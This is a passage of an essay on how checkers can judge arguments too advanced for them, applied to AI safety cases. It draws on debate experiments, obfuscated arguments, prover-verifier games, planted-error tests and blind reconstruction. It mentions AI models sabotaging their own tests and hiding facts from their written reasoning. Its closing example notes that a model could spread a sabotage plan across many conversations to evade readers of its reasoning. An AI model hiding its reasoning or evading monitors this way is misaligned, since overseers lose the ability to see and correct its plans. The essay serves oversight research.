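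The assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is safe, but that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave without anyone noticing. For illustration, suppose each paper doubles the odds of safety. If the papers are independent, together they raise the odds from even to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of danger is about 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is still a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the odds are even again. The chance of danger is then about 5 per cent, roughly fifty times as high.

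Dependence like this can be hard to spot. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do, so checkers who compare the papers in pairs may miss it. Tossing two coins shows how this can happen. Knowing any one of three results (the first coin, the second coin and whether they match) tells you nothing about either of the others, but knowing two gives you the third. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would be simpler, but if the enhanced researcher chooses them, the checkers are trusting her judgement about what matters.

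Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors to be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Some apply much less to enhanced people. AI agents make strange mistakes, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Someone with a human brain would probably make more familiar ones, though nobody knows what mistakes a person with an IQ of 205 would make. AI agents can also produce far more research than people can review, and a group of enhanced humans couldn't write nearly as fast.

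Another reason to discount a checker's conviction is that developers train AI agents to win human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Funding, promotion and repeated review would put similar but weaker pressure on enhanced researchers. Bowkis and colleagues also fear that solutions for superintelligence may depend on arguments that no human can follow. The legibility requirement rules out such solutions, including any good ones.

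The remaining reason, correlation, carries over best from AIs to enhanced researchers. AI agents may share their training data and even their weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. Enhanced people would have different genes and different childhoods, so they should disagree more usefully than copies of one model do. But an early cohort might still share mistakes, as Benson-Tilsen fears. Agreement among ten of them would probably be stronger evidence than agreement among ten copies of an AI, and possibly weaker than agreement among ten ordinary researchers from rival schools of thought.

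Enhanced researchers' influence could make other people's work correlated too. If an enhanced researcher's definitions became standard, hundreds of ordinary researchers would build on them, and their results would appear to support her independently while depending on the same assumptions. Checkers could look for this by asking how much of the evidence would fail if a given assumption were false. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, a technique from safety engineering that maps such connections in a diagram with probabilities attached, though the diagram can include only connections that somebody has noticed.

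### Refusing an argument one cannot refute

A checker who can't find anything wrong with an argument may still have good reason not to accept it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes learning this as a young man from books of pseudohistory. He read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which proposes a drastic revision of ancient history, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too. The same thing happened with the replies to the rebuttals, and it continued for several more rounds.

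He escaped by reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other. For example, the story of Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors and ignore any further arguments on the subject, however good they sounded. He calls this "the correct Bayesian action", because if false arguments convince him as easily as true ones, his being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way.

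Alexander applies this policy only to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. He thinks most people are right to apply it much more widely. He also suspects that very clever people sometimes lack this defence because they have rarely been beaten by arguments above their own level. That is only a guess, but if he is right, the legibility requirement has a problem, since institutions would presumably choose the cleverest checkers they could find, such as a leading mathematician who may never have met anyone able to out-argue her.

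The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* that you can sometimes know an argument is misleading even if you have spent a long time on it, found every step compelling and failed to find a flaw. A slick proof that 1 equals 2 is an easy case. Fantl also thinks that being an amateur can make it easier to keep your knowledge while dismissing an argument against it, though Ballantyne (2024) questions this in *Let Me Think About It More*. Even expert checkers might be amateurs compared with an enhanced researcher.

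Fantl's defence works only for people who already know that an argument's conclusion is false. Checkers might know this if someone argued that an AI caught sabotaging its own tests should run a power station. They will rarely know that a serious safety plan will fail, but they don't need to, since they can decline to rely on a plan without refuting the argument for it.

But refusing arguments can also mean missing discoveries. Alexander says that people who never learn this kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or follow cranks like Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Enhanced researchers are supposed to make that sort of discovery, so there is little point in having them if checkers refuse every surprising conclusion.

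Suppose an enhanced researcher presents 100 conclusions, of which 90 are true. Checkers who refuse them all lose 90 truths. At the earlier rates for the abler author, checkers who accept whatever convinces them would accept about 86 true conclusions and 7 false ones. That is much better than refusing them all if the conclusions are about which experiments to run next, since a failed experiment wastes only time and money, but it would be terrible if each conclusion were a reason to launch a superintelligence.

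### How irreversible stakes change the threshold

People can work out roughly how sure they need to be by comparing the gain from acting on a true conclusion (G) with the loss from acting on a false one (L), both measured against waiting. Acting is worth it when the probability that the conclusion is true is greater than L ÷ (G + L). When the gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, so the abler author's 58 per cent is enough. When the loss is 999 times the gain, the threshold is 99.9 per cent.

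The ordinary author could raise the probability that an argument is right from 50 to 99.9 per cent by convincing four independent checkers. The abler one would have to convince 23, without a single failure. If there were also a 1 per cent chance that all the checkers shared a blind spot, their agreement could never raise the probability above 99 per cent, however many there were. For a decision that requires 99.9 per cent, a better way to expose errors would help more than additional checkers.

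Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the related point that when experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, their figure is the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. The overall risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the case is flawed, and a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about eleven in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the case is flawed.

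Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg examined fears that particle physics experiments might cause a disaster, taking into account the chance that the safety argument is itself flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. A brilliant author makes flaws less likely, but if she is so far ahead of her checkers that they couldn't find the remaining ones, their checking can't lower that limit much further.

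High stakes have the opposite effect on warnings. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before decision-makers should listen. It compares people who warn about AI to the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. This is another reason to take an enhanced researcher's unexplained doubts more seriously than her unexplained confidence.

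This could let an enhanced researcher, or anyone else, block almost anything by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that decision-makers can consider who is raising the concern, and that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. The first reply is less useful when the person raising the concern is enhanced, because people find her credibility hard to judge.

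All these thresholds assume that waiting is fairly safe, as it might be if governments had halted the race to build superintelligence. An enhanced researcher could argue that it isn't, perhaps because a rival is about to launch something worse. If waiting has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a failed launch would be equally bad, launching is the better choice once the plan is more than 90 per cent likely to work. Her argument would have lowered the threshold from 99.9 to 90 per cent without making the plan any safer. Checkers should therefore ask her to support the claim that waiting is dangerous with an argument they can reconstruct, as they would for the plan itself.

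## Opposing arguers, planted errors and blind reconstruction

Checkers who would never have found a flaw in an enhanced researcher's argument might still recognise it if somebody pointed it out. Another enhanced researcher could help them by arguing the other side, but the checkers would then have to decide which of two much abler people is right.

Goldman called this position the novice/2-expert problem, though he was thinking of ordinary experts. A novice can consider the experts' arguments, qualifications and track records, any interests that might bias them, and what other experts think. Track records help most when events show who was right. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Claims about superintelligence can rarely be tested this way before the answer matters.

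Goldman thought novices could learn something from an exchange between experts even if they couldn't follow it, for example by noticing that only one expert answers every objection. He also warned that practised debaters and coached witnesses seem better informed than they are. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that such methods reliably lead novices to a better-justified view. It also considers it hopeless for novices to settle the issue themselves, because they lack the experts' training. Checkers under the legibility requirement would have a similar task. They would be experts too, but their expertise would help them less as the ability gap grew.

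### How a debate is meant to work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a contest to help judges who can't settle a question alone. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers, and training rewards whichever convinces the judge. The proposal relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska debater has no answer, so Bali wins. If the Alaska debater is good at choosing its best objection, the judge can infer that the objections nobody raised, such as jet lag or the cost of flights, would have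 failed too.

This inference lets people judge arguments that are too long to read. If a claim depends on ten others, each of those on ten more, and so on for five levels, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom. The debaters follow one path down, and the judge checks only the claim at the end. The method fails if the debater who is right can't find the right path, so the two sides must be well matched. The essay also suggests that debate may help only judges above a certain level of ability and make weaker judges' biases worse, though it calls this an intuition.

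### Debates with human judges

The early experiments mostly used questions about a story that the judges couldn't read in full. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer such questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had more success by letting debaters quote from a story hidden from the judge. Their judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AIs also helped, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive.

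Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that Khan also found that judges with only one adviser agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate. An opponent may therefore matter more as the arguer becomes more capable. But the debaters' main advantage in these experiments was that they had read the story, and a judge can often settle a dispute about a story by looking at a quotation.

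Recchia and colleagues tested a simple kind of debate on 192 people without specialist knowledge. Each person answered four questions on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could discuss each question with an AI model that they knew was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

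People were right 71 per cent of the time after talking to the model, up from about 55 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by always agreeing with it. Reading both sides made no reliable difference overall, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong, a comparison the researchers hadn't planned. The published figures imply that people sided with the model on about 82 per cent of the questions it got right and 62.5 per cent of those it got wrong, so their agreement was weak evidence that it was right.

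In 40 of the 72 cases where someone avoided the model's mistake, they had noticed contradictions in its answers or worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways. In another experiment, people who researched the model's long answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single adviser argued for one of the two statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8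 per cent.

The debate group had more room to improve, so the comparison probably overstates debate's advantage somewhat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies another problem with such comparisons. An adviser forced to defend an answer it doesn't believe is an artificially weak alternative to debate, whereas an honest enhanced researcher would choose her own side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate better than a single adviser on controversial factual claims, where human judges reached 70.1 per cent accuracy.

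An opponent probably helps people, at least when the dispute is about facts. But judges who are wrong 30 or 40 per cent of the time are far too unreliable to approve a superintelligence. Checkers with months to work should do better than these participants, if the opponent can find the flaw.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions under increasingly careful rules. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the opponent to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

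The simplest example uses a huge number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factors below some point and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor, which could take longer than the age of the universe. Whichever half the judge picks, the dishonest debater divides it again.

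Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this particular trick. Judging arguments about ordinary subjects is harder, and they describe a method of misleading people that works on many such subjects. Someone using it starts with the answer they have to defend and finds a supporting claim that would probably be true if that answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. They argue for that claim, then repeat the process. After ten rounds, someone defending a wrong answer has relied on perhaps five false claims without knowing which ones are false.

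An honest researcher who is sure of her conclusion could follow the same recipe without meaning to.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. An opponent who knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the error can say only that each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the wrong one. Someone attacking a sound argument could say the same. If the judge checks one step, it will almost certainly be correct in both cases. Carlos Simpson was in the honest opponent's position when he had a counterexample to Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem but couldn't find the mistake in their proof.

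Requiring arguments to be short would rule out too many good ones. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, reasoning that is short for an AI can become impossibly long once every step has to be simple enough for a person to judge. Human experts have a milder version of this problem. Barnes and Christiano note that experts can often be justifiably 90 per cent sure of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, because they think in concepts the layperson lacks. An enhanced researcher's good arguments may therefore look as long and fragile as her bad ones.

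Some of their other rules are still useful. To stop debaters from changing what a vague word means, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, with no record of what was said afterwards. Nobody can copy an enhanced researcher, but checkers could question two co-authors separately about what they meant by "deception".

### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the opponent shouldn't have to find the flaw. The argument's author, called the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The author then picks one of these estimates, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides the claim it applies to in the same way. At the last level, a human judges the claim directly.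 The author scores points for correctly saying whether an estimate is too high or too low, and scores more when the error is larger.

Suppose she divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. Her opponent can say that the whole claim is false but each part is 90 per cent likely to be true. Whichever part she challenges is probably true. If it is, his estimate is only ten percentage points too low, and she gains little. If she divides that part into ten in the same way, his error shrinks to about one point.

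A dishonest opponent can also use the same tactic against a sound argument. The proposal therefore works well only for what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts can make only a small difference to the conclusion. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug have results indicating that it works. The majority would be wrong only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies were wrong. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, even if the errors are related. But in a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, a 1 per cent chance of error in each could add up to certain failure.

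The method rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are sound, which is appropriate for an irreversible decision. It also gives an enhanced researcher a reason to support a safety claim with several separate lines of evidence instead of one long chain of reasoning.

The guarantee is only that honesty is rewarded on average, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular question. It also requires an opponent who can produce estimates the author can't tell from the truth. The proof constructs this opponent from the author's own abilities, but nobody could run the procedure because it needs the right answers. AI training might find such an opponent anyway, but someone would have to recruit one for an enhanced researcher.

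An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false, and the last three of its six authors found and fixed the mistake. According to the acknowledgements, the Lean proof checker also rejected Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions.

### Rewarding explanations that others can check

Authors could also learn to write arguments in which mistakes are easy to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large AI model to do this on school maths problems with known answers. They call a model's solutions legible if a weaker reader accepts the right ones and similar models can't fool that reader with wrong ones. A legibility requirement most needs the second condition, which reader satisfaction doesn't measure.

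The training goes in rounds. In each round, a much smaller model, the verifier, learns to score right solutions higher than wrong ones. The large model then writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it is rewarded for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role it is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The next round starts with a fresh verifier, which trains on a mixture that includes these solutions and so has to learn to detect the new misleading ones.

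The researchers gave people 45 seconds to say whether a solution was right. As they trained the large model only to get right answers, its solutions became harder to judge and eventually almost unreadable. In the game, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately with each round. By the end, they did as well with them as with the untrained model's solutions, and the model solved more problems than it had before training. But it solved fewer than the version trained only for right answers, 60 per cent against 80 according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

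The sneaky solutions became subtler. In one, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Each gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the rooms correctly but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons rather than three, and each flatmate's share comes to $100 instead of $75. People seemed to catch fewer of these errors as training went on, but this was a small pilot, and tiredness or practice may have affected the results.

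Kirchner and colleagues also varied the gap between the two models. Training worked when the verifier had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced nonsense. They suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, but they can't rule out badly chosen settings. Nobody knows how to convert these differences in computing power into IQ points.

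Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a weaker model can check it. Accuracy was 57.0 per cent for the solver, 56.9 per cent for the translated solutions and only 22.3 per cent for their version of the older method. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

In the same way, an enhanced researcher could reason however she likes and then write a separate argument for other people. That would preserve more of her research taste. But a translator who must keep the original answer will sometimes defend a wrong one. Kim and Lee discourage this by penalising translations that make wrong answers convincing, which they can do only because they know the right answers.

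### Testing the checkers

The sneaky solutions suggest a way to test checkers. An institution could insert deliberate errors into some arguments and count how many the checkers find. Airport security uses a similar test, in which X-ray screens show the image of a weapon that isn't in the bag.

Ordinary peer review does badly on such tests. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found fewer than three errors in the first paper and about three in the last, and training made little difference. Reviewers sometimes stop listing faults once they have found enough to reject a paper, so they may have noticed more errors than they reported. Checkers would have much more time than these reviewers, but an institution should measure how much that helps.

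Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real ones remain. If checkers find eight of ten planted errors and four real ones, they are probably finding about 80 per cent of both kinds, so one more real error may remain. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out a substantial miss rate, because checkers who find 74 per cent of errors would still find all ten planted ones about one time in twenty.

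The estimate is fair only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. An unenhanced person would probably plant mistakes that other unenhanced people can see, and checkers who caught them all might become overconfident. It would be better to have another enhanced researcher plant the errors, especially if she used mistakes that had once fooled her. She still wouldn't plant any that she can't recognise as errors.

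### Rebuilding from the premises alone

In blind reconstruction, checkers receive only an argument's definitions, premises and conclusion, and have to work out the steps between them on their own. They never read the argument itself, because a persuasive one is hard to forget. The author's wording, examples and order of presentation therefore can't influence them. If she left out a premise because it seemed obvious, they are likely to get stuck where it is needed.

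Some scientists have done something similar with data. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. Each analysis might have looked reasonable on its own, but comparing them showed how much the result depended on choices a reader might not have noticed.

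Giving some teams the opposite conclusion, without telling them so, would help. If they can derive it just as easily from the same premises, the premises don't settle the question and at least one team has made a mistake or added an assumption. Teams that know their conclusion might be the wrong one also have a reason to stay suspicious of their own reasoning.

The method will reject many good arguments, because finding a proof is much harder than following one. Institutions could reduce this problem by releasing the author's intermediate steps one at a time and recording how many each team needs. A team that needs one step out of twenty has still largely rebuilt the argument, but the more steps a team needs, the more of the argument it has read rather than rebuilt.

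The method protects readers better against being misled by the author than against errors that come naturally to everyone. Kempe's double swap may have been such an error.

### Keeping the judges apart

Several teams are useful only if they don't copy each other. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven AI models from different companies judge whether computer programs were correct. They first judged alone, then saw each other's verdicts and reasons and judged again. On the 291 programs that could be followed throughout, the judges were unanimous 39.5 per cent of the time before the exchange and 95.2 per cent after. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent.

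The exchange mostly removed the disagreement that could have warned of errors. At first, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. One judge had correctly found a bug but withdrew the objection because most of the others disagreed.

Shu then replaced the real verdicts with random ones and stock reasons. Judges who changed their minds moved towards the random majority 89.5 per cent of the time. But asking the judges to look again without showing them any other verdicts produced about 80 per cent of the rise in unanimity, so following the crowd isn't the whole explanation. The programs he could track were also easier than average, because some judges often gave unusable answers on disputed programs.

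People may not behave like these models, but Carro and colleagues' human judges also gained no accuracy from discussion. They were right 52 per cent of the time before reading a debate, 63 per cent after reading it and 62 per cent after discussing it, though the initial rise could be due to chance. The most accurate method, at 65.3 per cent, combined the judges' separate votes and gave more weight to confident judges.

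Checkers should therefore record their verdicts and reasons before they learn what anyone else thinks, and keep those first verdicts on file. They can talk afterwards, since one of them may have seen a flaw the others missed. It also helps if they have different backgrounds. When Carro and colleagues used panels of seven copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5 per cent against 8.6). In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8 per cent against 11.1).

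### Who would oppose an enhanced researcher

An opponent of ordinary ability may add little. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The best opponent for an enhanced researcher would therefore be another enhanced researcher, which would mean enhancing at least two people before relying on either.

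Benson-Tilsen's worry that members of an early cohort would check one another less applies here too. An institution could pay opponents for each flaw that checkers confirm, and occasionally ask an author to plant a serious one. An opponent who keeps missing planted flaws either isn't trying or can't see them.

Blind spots that an opponent shares with the author are harder to deal with. Suppose an opponent finds 80 per cent of the flaws she is capable of seeing. If she can see every flaw in the argument, she misses one in five. If half are invisible to both her and the author, she misses three in five, and the debate will look just as lively. Opponents from a different cohort, enhanced by a different method and trained in a different school of thought, should share fewer of the author's blind spots.

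AI systems might notice other problems. Using them only as critics would require less trust than asking them to solve alignment, since checkers could examine for themselves any step the AI flagged.

Opponents will sometimes talk checkers out of a sound argument, but for an irreversible decision that seems a reasonable price.

### One alignment claim from start to finish

Suppose an enhanced researcher makes a claim about the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. She says that if developers never reward a model for how this reasoning looks, people who read it will see any complicated plan for sabotage before the model can carry it out. She gives three premises:

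1. The developers have never rewarded the model for how its reasoning looks.
2. The model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing it down.
3. A model that has never earned a reward for disguising its reasoning won't disguise it.

She files the argument, her notes and her 95 per cent confidence in it, and can't change them afterwards. Checkers then confirm the first premise by reading the training code. To test the second, they give the model planning puzzles without letting it write anything down. It solves puzzles that take three steps but fails at those that take ten, so the second premise looks right for this model.

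Meanwhile, six teams who haven't seen her argument spend two months on blind reconstruction. Four receive her premises and conclusion, and two receive her premises and the opposite conclusion. Three of the four succeed, but only by adding the premise that rewarding the model's answers doesn't affect its reasoning. One of the two teams given the opposite conclusion reaches it by denying that premise. It argues that a model that learns to leave awkward facts out of its answers might also learn to leave them out of its reasoning.

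The researcher had never stated that premise because it seemed obvious to her. She now designs an experiment that rewards small models for hiding a fact in their answers. In some of the models, the fact disappears from the reasoning as well. She changes the training method so that one model does the reasoning and a separate one writes the answer. When she repeats the experiment, the fact no longer disappears from the reasoning. She files a new version of the argument that includes the missing premise.

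An opponent from another cohort then gives a probability for each premise. She accepts most of them, but gives the second only a 60 per cent chance of holding for much abler models, which might plan ten steps ahead without writing anything. The author says this is too low, but has no evidence about models that nobody has built, so she limits her claim to models that fail the ten-step puzzles.

Finally, twenty experts who have taken no part so far each read the argument alone. Ten receive a version in which the opponent has planted an error. Eight of them find the error, and eight of the ten who read the real version approve it. An expert is therefore about four times as likely to approve the real version as a version with a planted error. A single approval then has a likelihood ratio of about four, if real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones and the sample isn't misleading.

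Of the two who objected to the real version, one has misread a definition. The other points out that a model could spread a plan over thousands of separate conversations, so that no reader would see enough of it to recognise it. Nobody can answer her objection, so the institution accepts the claim only for plans that fit within one conversation, even though a large majority approved the argument. It also limits the claim to models that fail the ten-step puzzles. Developers can use that result for some of their existing systems, but not for a superintelligence, which would presumably solve the puzzles without writing anything down.
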